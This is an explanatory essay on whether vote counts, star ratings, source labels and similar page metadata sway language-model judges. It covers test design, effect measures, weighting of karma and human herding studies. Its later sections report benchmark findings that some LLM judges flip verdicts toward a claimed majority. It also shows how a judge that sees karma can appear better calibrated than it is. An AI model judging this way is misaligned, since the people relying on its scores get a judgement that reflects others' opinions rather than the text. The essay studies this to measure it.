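# Do vote counts and other page metadata bias a language model's judgement of a text?

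## How page metadata reaches a language model, and how its influence is measured

People now use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to grade writing. An LLM judge is a language model asked to score, rank or classify a text. Text from the web usually comes with page metadata, which is information on or about the page but outside the text being judged, such as a forum post's vote count, a product review's star rating, or a scientific paper's journal and author names. If a judge scores the same text differently when the metadata changes, the score no longer measures the text alone. Anyone who relies on the score then needs to know how large the change is, which way it goes, and whether it makes the verdict better or worse.

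*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes three ways a language model can judge text: pointwise, where it scores one text; pairwise, where it picks the better of two; and listwise, where it orders or selects from a longer list. A typical pointwise prompt, such as the sample in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), contains an instruction to rate material from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and an empty slot for that material. Whatever a program pastes into the slot becomes the material to rate. If the program pastes in a whole web page, nothing in the prompt marks where the text ends and the metadata begins.

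Such judges are already used in many places. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) lists search, recommendation systems and essay scoring among their uses, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adds document triage, such as picking out papers that deserve a human reader. Popov (2026) reports in *Same Text, Different Filename* that leading economics journals began in 2026 to use an AI tool, Refine.ink, to check the technical quality of submissions before publication. In a post written with Brooks, Alejandro Botas had a model grade every fourth post since 2024 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The model graded each post from 1 to 10, using a scoring guide and some context from related earlier posts. Botas then compared the grades with the posts' karma, the forum's vote total, as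 a rough check on the grader. This check is useful only if the grader's input excludes karma, since a model that saw the vote count could match the voters' judgement by copying it, whatever the quality of the argument.

### From web page to plain text

A language model takes in text, so a program must first convert the web page to text. The program fetches the page's HTML (the markup in which web pages are written), removes the tags and passes on the rest, often as Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links. OpenClaw's *Web fetch*, a tool for an AI agent, works this way. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* gives the company's Claude models the page's text, address, title and retrieval time. The address identifies the site that published the text, even if the site's name appears nowhere else.

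Neither tool runs the scripts on a page, so a vote count that a script loads after the page opens will not reach the model, while a count that the server writes into the HTML can. Menus and other text outside the main content may also get through. *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* reports a test in which Claude fetched a short page and estimated that navigation took up roughly the first 60 to 65% of the characters. A newer version of Anthropic's tool lets Claude write code that filters the page before the text enters its input. Whether the karma line reaches the model then depends on what that code selects as relevant.

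Forums differ in which metadata they include in a page's text. GreaterWrong is an alternative viewer for the forum LessWrong. The plain text of a listing on its *site meta* page puts the author, date, points, number of comments and reading time together, and one old entry has "170 points" and "104 comments" directly under its title. LessWrong itself offers Markdown pages for AI agents, with separate addresses for a post and its comments. *nab 0.11.0*, a program that fetches pages for language models, uses those addresses, and the sample post in its code consists of a title, a line with the author's name, and the body. The program also keeps a separate record with fields for author and engagement. It leaves both fields empty for LessWrong posts, although the text still includes the author's name.

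The software group Roots wrote a plugin that converts Discourse forum pages to Markdown. Its announcement, *Discourse to Markdown Plugin*, lists the address, category, tags, author and timestamps as included by default, but doesn't list likes. An ordinary text extractor may still keep the like count. In the flattened text of that announcement, "12 Likes" appears on its own line between the post and the first reply.

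Here is an invented post as it might arrive from an invented site, the Quayside Forum. Its agreement votes show whether readers agree with the post, and are counted separately from votes on whether they value it.

```
Quayside Forum   Home   Latest   Top   Log in
Hand-washing posters probably did not cut our sick days
Mara Lindqvist   14 March 2026
142 karma   61 agreement   2 comments

In January our office put up posters about hand-washing. By March, sick days had fallen by a fifth. I doubt the posters did it. Sick days fall every spring, and the office across the road, which has no posters, saw the same drop. Before we buy posters for the other six buildings, we should hang them in three and compare.

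Comments, sorted by top
Tomas R.   15 March 2026   38 karma   12 agreement
Clear and careful. This changed my mind.
jpk   15 March 2026   4 karma   0 agreement
How many people work across the road?
```

With only the body left, the model receives this:

```
In January our office put up posters about hand-washing. By
March, sick days had fallen by a fifth. I doubt that the
posters did it. Sick days fall every spring, and the office
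across the road, which has no posters, saw the same drop.
Before we buy posters for the other six buildings, we should
hang them in three and compare.
```

A score for the second version is a blind judgement, meaning that the model doesn't see the metadata, though the body can still contain clues about its author or reception. *ea forum cards* used roughly this method to have GPT-5.5 score the bodies of EA Forum posts on 41 dimensions.

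The line between a text and its metadata is partly a matter of choice. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) divides a paper into content (title and abstract) and metadata (authors, venue and citations). Under that rule, Lindqvist's title would stay. Comments are harder to classify. The praise from Tomas R. mostly reports a reader's opinion, but an answer to jpk's question could contain a fact that bears on whether Lindqvist is right.

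### Sorting the cues

The pieces of metadata on a page give different kinds of information, and a judge may respond to one and ignore another.

| Kind of cue | What it reports | In Lindqvist's post | On other pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity cue | What others thought or did | 142 karma, 61 agreement, Tomas R.'s praise | Likes, star ratings, review counts, citations, an earlier score |
| Source cue | Who wrote or published the text | Lindqvist's name, the Quayside Forum | Employer, journal, a label such as "written by an AI" |
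| Time or placement | When the text appeared and where it stands | 14 March 2026, the order of the comments | Search rank, place in a list of candidates |

Some cues belong in two rows. An author's h-index, the largest number h such that h of the author's papers have at least h citations each, describes the author but depends on other researchers' citations. Placement can also reflect votes. LessWrong lets an agent request comments sorted by "top", and the highest-voted comments still come first if a program then deletes every number. Experiments often mix the rows as well. Jinadu and colleagues alter both citation counts and affiliations, so if their full swap changes the model's choice, that result alone doesn't show whether popularity or source caused the change. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) generally varies one family of labels at a time: the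 text's origin (a human, a language model, an expert, unknown), its date, or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education.

The table leaves out length, formatting and tone because they are features of the text itself, though much of the research on LLM judges concerns them. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) defines bias in a judge as a systematic, non-random tendency that can pull its assessments away from an objective and fair standard, and its examples include favouring longer answers and overvaluing novelty. These tendencies are harder to isolate than a response to votes. An experimenter can change the karma on Lindqvist's post from 142 to 3 without changing the text, but doubling the post's length means adding sentences that may make the argument better or worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* states formally that comparisons between texts cannot, on their own, separate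 quality from the judge's preferences about presentation, so an analyst has to add an assumption.

### The paired test

In a paired test, the experimenter gives the model the same text twice, with different metadata, and compares the verdicts. Economists studied hiring discrimination in the same way, by sending employers matching CVs under different names, and Jinadu and colleagues took their design from those studies. A correlation would be much weaker evidence. If a model that can read the karma gives high scores to posts with high karma, it may be following the votes, or the model and the voters may both be responding to good arguments.

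Write S for the score, t for the text, and m and m′ for two sets of metadata. A judge is unbiased with respect to metadata if, for every text and every pair m and m′,

E[S | t, m] = E[S | t, m′].

E stands for the expected value, the average over many repeated requests. It is needed because a language model often chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a 6 one time and a 7 the next. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) sets a stricter standard called cue invariance, which requires the whole distribution of verdicts to stay the same, along with measurable properties of the judge's written explanation. A judge might always give Lindqvist a 6 without karma, but a 4 or an 8 with equal chance when it can read the karma. The expected score is 6 in both cases, so only the stricter standard detects that the judge has become far less reliable.

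The paired test measures influence. Whether a judge that breaks the equation has made a mistake depends on what the user asked. Jinadu and colleagues count a changed recommendation as bias because their user asked for the paper that best fits a query. They would not count it if the user had asked for highly cited work. A vote count can also be evidence about a text.

A test of karma counts has to separate the effect of the number from the effect of adding a line to the prompt. Suppose Lindqvist's post averages 7.0 with no karma line and 6.4 with "142 karma". The judge may be marking popular posts down, or the extra line may lower the score whatever number it holds. A third version with "3 karma" would help distinguish these explanations. If it also averages 6.4, the lower score comes from the presence of the line rather than the size of the number. Tapwal and colleagues include such checks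 in their design. They compare a blind condition with true labels, swapped labels, and a placebo badge that looks credible but carries no information. In a fifth condition, they show the swapped labels first and reveal the true ones afterwards.

Pairwise and listwise judging also need a control for position, because models can favour a text for where it appears. Marioriyad and colleagues run each pair of answers twice, swapping the labels the second time. Jinadu and colleagues keep the ten candidate papers in the same order while changing the metadata.

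The way metadata reaches the model may also affect the result. To test whether a document's filename affects its score, Popov sent the files through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models from different companies. OpenRouter cuts off the names of uploaded files, so Popov had to put the filename into the prompt as text, which may not have the same effect as a filename attached to an upload.

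### Measures of effect

The simplest measure is the score shift, the average change in score when only the metadata changes. If the model gives Lindqvist's post an average score of 6.5 with 3 karma and 7.1 with 142, the post's shift is +0.6 points. An experiment with many posts averages their shifts.

For verdicts such as "recommend" or "reject", the natural measure is the share flipped. If 30 of 200 posts get a different verdict when the karma changes, the share flipped is 15%. This measure ignores the direction of the changes. If 22 of the 30 posts moved from "reject" to "recommend" and 8 moved the other way, the net change is 14 posts, or 7%. Papers do not always distinguish the two measures. Marioriyad and colleagues define their "verdict shift rate" as the proportion of judgements that change when the labels are swapped, but their table for the date labels gives a net figure, which is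 how often the judge picks the first answer when it carries the newer date minus how often it picks that answer when it carries the older one. A net figure can never exceed the share flipped and may be well below it. Jinadu and colleagues report both the share flipped and how many of the flips favoured the paper with more prestige.

A judge model sometimes changes its verdict even when it gets the same prompt twice. If this happens on 9% of posts, and 15% of verdicts flip when the karma is altered, about 6 percentage points of that flip rate can be attributed to the karma. Experimenters can remove most of this noise by making the model always choose its most probable next word, as Marioriyad and colleagues did, or measure it by repeating each request.

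Cohen's d is the difference between two average scores divided by a standard deviation. If the averages differ by 0.6 points and the standard deviation is 1.2 points, d is 0.5, which is conventionally called a medium effect. Readers can use d to compare a study on a ten-point scale with one on a hundred-point scale, but only if both used the same kind of standard deviation. The 1.2 points might be the standard deviation of scores across different posts. Repeated scores for one post could easily have a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, and dividing the same shift by 0.3 gives a d of 2.

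The spread between repeated scores also determines how many requests an experiment needs. In Popov's pilot run, the standard deviation after allowing for the document and the label was about 0.54 points on a 0 to 10 scale. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points, Popov planned 152 requests to each model for every combination of document and filename. A test with only one request per version can miss a shift of that size or mistake noise for one.

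An average can also hide what happens to individual texts. Suppose 142 karma raises the score of Lindqvist's post by 0.8 points and lowers the score of another post by 0.8. The average shift is zero, yet the judge fails the invariance condition for both posts. Computing the shift for each text, then measuring how the shifts spread around their average, reveals such effects. Popov does this by dividing the influence of a filename into a persistent part, common to all documents, and a part specific to each document. This requires repeated requests and a correction for noise, because with only a few scores per text the individual shifts will scatter around zero even if the judge ignores the filename.

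Which part matters more depends on how the scores are used. If every post on the Quayside Forum gained 0.6 points from its karma line, their order would stay the same, so an editor who picks the ten best would pick the same ten. An editor who accepts everything above 7 would accept more posts. If some posts instead gained 0.8 points and others lost 0.8, the number above 7 might hardly change, but the ten best could be different posts.

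## When a vote count is evidence and when it misleads

The paired test counts any response to karma as a departure from judging the text alone. A sensible person might object that karma can be useful information. Someone who reads Lindqvist's post and sees its 142 karma learns that other people read it and mostly approved, and a few of them may know more about sick leave than this reader does. A language model that raises its score for the same reason may be doing what a careful person would do.

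The objection is right in some cases but not others, depending on how much the judge can learn from the text alone and how well the votes track what the user wants judged.

### When a reading makes the votes redundant

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who knows only who is speaking gives the geologist's claim a 90% probability and the teenager's 10%. Both speakers then present full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out. If the listener can follow the arguments, the geologist should now have a minor advantage at best. But a listener who knows only the speakers' credentials can still learn a lot from their arguments.

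The term for this is screening off, which means that one piece of evidence makes another uninformative. Yudkowsky explains it with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it runs, the pavement is slippery with a probability of 90%. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Arguments stand in a similar position between the truth and expert opinion. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts come to believe the claims because they meet those arguments. For a listener who has the whole argument,

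P(truth | argument, expert belief) = P(truth | argument).

We can substitute karma for expert belief in this equation. If people upvoted Lindqvist's post because of its reasoning, the upvotes add no evidence once a judge has fully understood that reasoning.

Yudkowsky accepts that a speaker's reputation still matters in some cases. A listener who can't follow a technical argument hears only "impressive noises" and has to rely on reputation. Experts are also more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a single step may take decades of experience. The economist Robin Hanson replied that people rarely give their full technical case to an audience able to assess it, and that the arguments they do give are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people usually defer too much when they can partly evaluate an argument. By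 contrast, a much later commenter warned that popular cranks win over audiences who wrongly believe they can follow the technical details, and that one flaw the audience misses can invalidate the whole argument.

Whether a vote count is useful evidence depends largely on the question the judge has to answer. If the question is how well Lindqvist argues, everything relevant is in the post, so karma can help only by making up for a poor reading. But karma can help even a perfect reader judge whether hand-washing posters work, because voters may know facts that the post leaves out. For example, a voter who works across the road may know that the other office did have posters, and vote the post down for that reason.

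### How much weight karma deserves

A small calculation shows how a judge should combine its own reading with the votes. Let the quality of posts on the Quayside Forum follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The judge's reading of a post equals its true quality plus a random error with variance s². Karma, put on the same scale, equals true quality plus an error with variance 4. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate of quality from a reading r and karma k is

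(r/s² + k/4) / (1 + 1/s² + 1/4).

Each piece of evidence counts in proportion to the inverse of its error variance. The 1 in the denominator stands for the judge's prior knowledge that most posts are close to average.

Suppose s² = 1, the reading is +1 and karma is +3, which is only about 1.3 standard deviations above average because karma varies more than quality does. The estimate is 1/2, or 0.50, without karma and (1 + 0.75)/2.25, or 0.78, with it. A judge that raised its score by this much would be using the votes correctly.

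The table repeats the calculation for better and worse readers, keeping the reading at +1 and karma at +3. The second column converts each error variance into how often a judge with that much error would pick the better of two random posts.

| Error variance of the reading | Picks the better of two posts | Estimate without karma | Estimate with karma | Weight on karma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
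| 4 | 65% | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 85% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 97% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

A poor reader should rely on karma, but the weight on karma should shrink towards zero as the reader gets better at judging the text. A more accurate reading screens off more of the karma, meaning that karma adds less information about the text's quality.

A judge can still go wrong by giving real evidence too much weight. Suppose a judge with s² = 1 takes its blind estimate and adds a fraction w of the karma. Its expected squared error is 0.5 − w + 5w². At w = 0.1 the error falls from 0.50 to 0.45. At w = 0.2 it is back at 0.50, and at w = 0.3 it reaches 0.65, so the judge would do better to ignore the karma. A language model won't necessarily use a sensible weight, and only experiments can show how strongly models respond to votes.

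The calculation also assumes that the judge and the voters make different mistakes. Suppose the voters make every mistake the judge makes, perhaps because both overrate confident writing, and add some of their own. Karma is then the judge's reading plus noise, so its correct weight is zero, even though its error variance is still 4 and it still correlates with quality. Language models learn from text written by people, including forum posts, so they probably share some of the voters' weaknesses.

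### How well models read research

Nobody needs votes to know whether a proof is valid if a program can check it line by line. Judging whether a research idea is good is much harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals to test whether models prefer the same proposal as experienced researchers. The researchers who labelled the pairs discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark keeps only labels they gave with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match the labels 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched them 60% of the time.

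If the researchers' preferences are a fair stand-in for quality, a score of 60% corresponds to the top row of the table. A judge with that score should give karma more than twice the weight of its own reading. The researchers scored 77%, a little better than the middle row. This evidence supports the objection that, for hard research questions, a model that consulted a good crowd would judge better than one that relied on itself.

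This result matches the table only loosely, though. With 92 pairs, the sampling error is about 5 percentage points, so it is uncertain whether 60% is better than chance. Baig and colleagues selected pairs on which researchers felt sure, and those are probably easier to judge than two proposals picked at random. The test may also understate how well both researchers and models can judge proposals. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and believed that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. A model that reasoned for longer or looked up earlier work might do better, and vote counts might then help it less.

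Lindqvist's post is also much easier to judge than a research proposal. A model can recognize without specialist knowledge that a comparison with the office across the road is relevant and that one spring is a short period, so the lower rows of the table are probably the better guide for posts like it.

### Grading a judge against the votes

Developers sometimes treat votes as the correct answers when testing a language model's judgement. If the model can see the votes, its score can be badly inflated.

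A judge's blind scores might correlate 0.30 with karma, with both scaled to variance 1. If the karma then leaks into the prompt and the judge adds 0.3 times the karma to each score, the covariance between score and karma doubles from 0.30 to 0.60, while the variance of the scores rises from 1 to 1.27. The new correlation is 0.60 divided by the square root of 1.27, or 0.53. The judge appears much better, although its reading of the posts hasn't changed.

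Seeing the karma may even make the model's scores worse. Suppose the scores it gives without seeing karma correlate 0.50 with true quality, and karma contains no information about quality beyond what those scores capture. Adding the karma then lowers the correlation to 0.48. A developer who chose between prompts by how well their scores agree with karma would still pick the prompt that reveals it.

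It therefore matters whether the grading model in Botas's EA Forum project with Brooks was given each post's karma. They don't say directly in their write-up, but Botas calls the model's input restrictive, which suggests that it didn't include the karma of the post being graded. The project did have karma data, because a separate metric used the karma of related posts to forecast each post's karma. Botas also published the code and prompts, so anyone can check exactly what the model received.

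Botas found that the more capable models in the GPT-5 series gave scores that correlated more strongly with karma, and that a more careful prompt raised the correlation for GPT-5 mini. Botas took this as a sign that the scores track real epistemic quality to some extent. The correlation was also stable for posts from before and after the models' knowledge cutoff, so the models probably weren't relying on memorised vote counts. But a grader that can't see karma may still agree with it for reasons other than quality. Botas acknowledges that a text may reveal facts that predict karma without affecting quality, such as who the author is. Polished prose and familiar vocabulary could have the same effect. A more capable model's scores could therefore correlate more strongly with karma because the model is better at recognising good arguments, because it is better at guessing what the forum's members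 like, or both.

Forecasting benchmarks have a related problem, because a model can sometimes score better by copying a crowd's forecast. These benchmarks test how well a model predicts future events, and many of their questions come from prediction markets, where a crowd has already produced a probability. ForecastBench, for example, tests models both with and without the crowd's number in the prompt. Suppose a model would forecast 50% on its own, the crowd's forecast is 80%, and the event happens. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The model scores 0.25 with its own forecast and 0.04 if it copies the crowd.

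Unlike the judge that copies karma, this model has really become more accurate, because its forecasts are scored against the event rather than the crowd's opinion. Giving it the crowd's number makes sense when the goal is just a good forecast. Measuring the model's own reasoning requires either withholding that number or testing whether the model forecasts better than the crowd. When karma is the answer key, showing it to the model prevents a fair test of either accuracy or reasoning, because the hint is also the correct answer.

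### How early votes shape later ones

Votes would be very strong evidence if every voter read the post and judged it independently, because the errors of 142 independent readers would largely cancel out. But if the errors of any two readers correlate at just 0.2, the 142 readers provide only about as much evidence as five independent ones, since 142/(1 + 141 × 0.2) is 4.9. Such correlation can come from herding, in which early votes influence later voters.

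Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran the best-known experiment on herding, published in 2013 as *Social Influence Bias*. On a site where people discuss news, they gave randomly selected new comments a single artificial upvote. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the paper, summarises the results. The first person to view one of these comments was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first viewer of an untreated comment. By the end of the five-month experiment, the upvoted comments had ratings 25% higher on average. The researchers gave other comments an artificial downvote, but users tended to correct those scores. The researchers detected the upward effect in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

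Some of the increase came from changed opinions and some from more people voting. The site did not sort its comments by popularity. On a forum that does, an early upvote also makes a comment more visible, so the total effect could be larger.

Gwern ran a similar experiment on LessWrong in 2012, described in *LW anchoring experiment*. After publishing a post, Gwern or another participating author flipped a coin. On heads, Gwern's second account left a comment that began "Upvoted" and gave a generic reason, such as "just enough math". On tails, the comment began "Downvoted" and gave a reason such as "not enough math". The account did not vote on the post. Thirty days later, Gwern recorded the post's karma.

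The experiment ended early with 17 posts. The eight that received praise averaged 44 karma and the nine that received criticism averaged 21. Without one hugely popular post, the average for praised posts drops to 33. A test that compares only the ranks of the posts gave a p-value of 0.11, or 0.20 without the popular post, so chance could easily explain the result, although the data are also compatible with a large effect. Gwern also fitted a Poisson regression, which produced a minuscule p-value, but that model assumes each point of karma is an independent event, which would be false if voters were herding.

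A much bigger experiment used a game called Fakey, which imitates a social media feed. Players saw the photo, headline and description of real news articles, about half of them from sources that fact-checkers and news organisations had flagged as low-credibility. The game showed a random number of likes and shares, up to a million, next to each article. *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation* (Avram, Micallef and colleagues, 2020) analysed about 120,000 articles and 8,600 players. As the number rose, players liked or shared low-credibility articles more often and chose to fact-check them less often, with rank correlations of 0.97 and −0.97. For mainstream articles, the correlations were 0.66 and −0.62.

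Avram and colleagues calculated these correlations after grouping articles by the size of the displayed number. The correlations therefore show how consistently behaviour changed from group to group, and they can be near-perfect even when the change is small. The direction is clear enough, and since the numbers were random, they caused the change. Players saw only a headline and a short description, and a reader with so little to judge should rely more on a crowd, as in the upper rows of the table. In Fakey, however, the crowd was fictitious, and players who trusted it shared more unreliable news.

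Two recent studies found no such effect. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed, ten posts at a time. They varied each post's rank between participants and hid the numbers of upvotes and comments from some of them. Each person chose up to three posts to read further, then rated six of the ten for relevance, quality and whether they seemed misleading. Showing the numbers changed the odds of a post being chosen by an estimated +14% (interval −23% to +63%) and had no significant effect on the ratings. Rank mattered more, as posts in the lower half of the feed had roughly 40% lower odds of being chosen than the same posts at the top, although fewer than 5% of participants said that position had influenced them. Rank did not change people's opinions of how good the posts were.

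Chan and colleagues' null result can't show what would happen if a post had 3 votes instead of 3,000. They displayed or hid each post's real vote count and did not invent new ones, and every post had already become popular enough to reach the feed. The results also may not carry over to essays, because only 4 of the 50 posts consisted of text.

Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, ran two experiments on software developers. The first used GitHub, a code-sharing site where users can give a project a star, similar to a social media like. Shen and Sood randomly selected 100 of 622 new packages for the programming language Python to receive extra stars. People they knew starred all 100, and they bought another 50 stars for each of 25 of these packages. The packages with only free stars ended up a median of 19 stars above the untreated ones, and the packages with paid stars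 ended up 69 above. Over the next five months, neither group gained detectably more downloads, and the stars did not lead to more activity on the projects' pages. In the second experiment, a script downloaded each of 4,814 packages 100 times to inflate its public download count. These packages also attracted no detectable extra downloads compared with 19,102 untouched packages.

Because a few packages have enormous download counts, only very large effects on average downloads would have shown up. The second experiment could reliably detect only changes in the average larger than about 83% of its value. Changes in the median were easier to rule out. A commercial campaign that kept buying stars for months might still increase downloads.

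Shen and Sood contrast their results with earlier experiments in which early popularity did increase later success. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built an artificial music market and found that displaying download counts increased the success of songs that were already ahead. Van de Rijt and colleagues (2014) found that small early endorsements increased later success on Kickstarter, Epinions, Wikipedia and Change.org. Shen and Sood suggest that developers behave differently because a bad package can break their own software, which gives them a reason to inspect the code and documentation. Developers may also know that stars are cheap to buy. This explanation fits the lack of herding that Muchnik and colleagues found in IT discussions. A coding agent that installs packages without much inspection would not have the same protection against being swayed by stars, and Shen and Sood propose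 testing whether such agents follow stars more than people do.

The experiments don't give a single estimate of how much herding affects a forum's karma. Herding seems strongest where voting is effortless and a mistaken vote has no consequences for the voter. Upvoting a forum essay is more like liking a news article than installing software, so I expect some herding in most forum karma. However, Gwern's experiment is the only one of these from LessWrong, and it was too small to settle the question.

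Researchers can remove part of the distortion if they know the order in which the votes arrived. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025) did this for StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*. They modelled each vote as depending on the answer's quality, length and position on the page, and on the share of earlier votes that were positive. They then estimated how people would have voted if position and earlier votes had had no influence. In effect, a vote counts for more if it goes against the majority or supports an answer far down the page.

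Liu and colleagues tested the method by comparing its ranking of answers with helpfulness scores from GPT-4o. On the politics site, the ranking by raw votes had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with GPT-4o's scores, so the two put about 54% of pairs in the same order. The adjusted ranking reached 0.26, or about 63% of pairs. Across the eight sites they report in detail, the correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.18 for raw votes and from 0.15 to 0.26 for the adjusted ranking.

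Some of this disagreement may come from errors in GPT-4o's scores. GPT-4o also saw the comments on each answer, which contain praise and complaints from other users, so its scores were not blind judgements. Still, agreement this weak is a reason to be cautious about treating raw votes as a measure of quality. An LLM judge that reads "142 karma" can't apply the correction either, because the page shows the vote total but not the order of the votes.

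### Votes and the size of the audience

Karma would have another weakness even if voters ignored each other. It adds votes up, so it grows with the number of people who vote. Suppose the Quayside Forum changes its font. A post complaining about the change gets 150 upvotes and 50 downvotes, for 100 karma. A careful post on estimating sick leave from incomplete records gets 28 upvotes and no downvotes, for 28 karma. Everyone who voted on the second post approved of it, but the first has more than three times its karma because more people have an opinion about the font than about estimating sick leave.

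The EA Forum shows the same pattern. Its ten highest-karma posts of 2022 were all about the effective altruism community, although posts on that subject received less than a third of the year's karma. The effect compounds because a post with more karma stays on the front page longer and collects more votes there.

Defenders of karma reply that it exists to help people decide what to read, and that broad appeal is useful for that purpose. This is a fair defence of karma on a front page, but it is also a reason for caution about using karma to measure quality. It also suggests that low karma is harder to interpret than high karma. A post with 300 karma has probably satisfied many readers, while a post with 5 may be bad or may be an excellent technical post that few people opened. The normal distributions in the worked example leave out this asymmetry.

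The EA Forum's Decade Review, in which users voted on how valuable older posts had proved to be, provides a rough check on karma. The correlation between a post's rank in the review and its rank by karma was about 0.47, close to the 0.45 correlation between karma and quality implied by an error variance of 4 in the worked example. The agreement is partly luck, because more than half of the review's top 150 posts were missing from the list of high-karma posts and were given an arbitrary low rank. The same community cast both sets of votes, so any taste for popular subjects could have influenced both.

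In 2026 LessWrong users debated whether the site should keep showing votes above a comment, where people see them before they have formed an opinion. Critics proposed moving the votes below the text or hiding them for the first hour. The main argument against this was that people only have time to read a small part of what they scroll past, and they need karma to choose. Visible scores also let readers upvote a decent comment that has received a couple of hasty downvotes. This fits the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, in which users corrected artificial downvotes.

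Using votes to save time makes sense for people, and for a program that has to decide which of 200 pages to open. But when an LLM judge already has all of Lindqvist's post in its prompt, reading it takes almost no effort, so the votes can't save any. They can only add information, and a program can still supply that information after the judge has scored the post without seeing the votes.

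## Experiments that show a model votes, ratings or earlier scores

A judge that relies too heavily on votes can do worse than one that ignores them, so it matters how much real models rely on them. Researchers study this by attaching an invented popularity cue to a text without changing the text itself. The cue may be a claimed majority, a percentage of satisfied reviewers, an earlier grade or the answers of other models. Like karma, these cues indicate what others thought, but none is a forum's vote total.

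### A claimed majority for one of two answers

The usual test comes from two benchmarks, CoBBLEr and CALM. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo et al., 2024) introduced CoBBLEr, which covers six biases, and reported signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons. One of the six is the bandwagon effect, in which a model shifts its judgement towards what a majority supposedly thinks. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang et al., 2025) included the same effect in CALM, which tests for twelve biases.

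In CALM's version, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. It then judges the same pair with an added sentence such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better". Ye and colleagues also repeated the request without the sentence to measure how often the verdict changed by chance. Claude 3.5 gave the same verdict 91.5% of the time on a plain repeat but only 61.0% of the time with the sentence, a gap of about 31 points. The gap was 13 points for GPT-4o and between 19 and 22 for the other four judges. The size of the claimed majority made little difference.

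Ye and colleagues do not say which answer the majority favoured. If a judge already prefers B, a claim that 90% of people prefer B gives it no reason to change its verdict, so the gaps may understate the effect of a majority that disagrees with the judge.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, removed this ambiguity. In October 2026 they reran the test on all 439 relevant CALM questions, with a claimed majority of 60, 70, 80 or 90% that always backed the worse answer. They also shuffled the order of the answers, because CALM's released data always puts the better one first. Their judges were seven LLMs and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The table shows how many more verdicts per 100 changed with the claimed majority than on a plain repeat.

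| Judge | Type | Extra changes per 100 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | LLM, 2026 | 1 (0 to 2) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | LLM, 2026 | 3 (1 to 6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | LLM, 2026 | 5 (4 to 7) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LLM, 2026 | 6 (4 to 9) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | LLM, 2026 | 6 (3 to 9) |
| GPT-4o | LLM, 2024 | 3 (1 to 5) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | LLM, 2024 | 15 (11 to 18) |
| Solar Decide | Decision model | 3 (0 to 6) |
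| Tev1 4B | Decision model | 4 (3 to 6) |
| D1 | Decision model | 7 (5 to 9) |
| Clef Flash | Decision model | 12 (9 to 15) |
| Kev 4B | Decision model | 19 (16 to 22) |
| Jev 1.13 | Decision model | 20 (16 to 24) |
| Perplexity Decider | Decision model | 26 (22 to 30) |
| Clef | Decision model | 27 (23 to 31) |

The 2026 LLMs respond weakly to the popularity claim, and some of this response may come from the presence of an extra sentence. As a control, Lukassen and colleagues added a note that one assistant "identifies as" a software engineer. This note changed between −1 and 2 verdicts per 100 beyond chance in the same five models. Haiku changed 2 with the control and 3 with the popularity claim, so the claim may have had almost no effect on it. Qwen3.8-27B changed −1 with the control and 6 with the popularity claim, which is harder to explain by the presence of an extra sentence.

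The GPT-4o results show that numbers from different papers are hard to compare. The model's gap was 13 points in CALM and 3 in the rerun. CALM used a setting that makes the model's output more random, a smaller sample of questions and perhaps a fixed order of answers, any of which could contribute to the difference. The weak response of the 2026 models is therefore not clear evidence of progress since GPT-4o, although it is clearly an improvement on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

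The rerun also produced a different result for the size of the majority. All eight decision models kept fewer verdicts when the claimed majority was 90% than when it was 60%. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 86% of its verdicts at 60% and 75% at 90%, while the median 2026 LLM fell only from 93% to 89%. The size of the majority seems to matter more for judges that tend to follow majorities.

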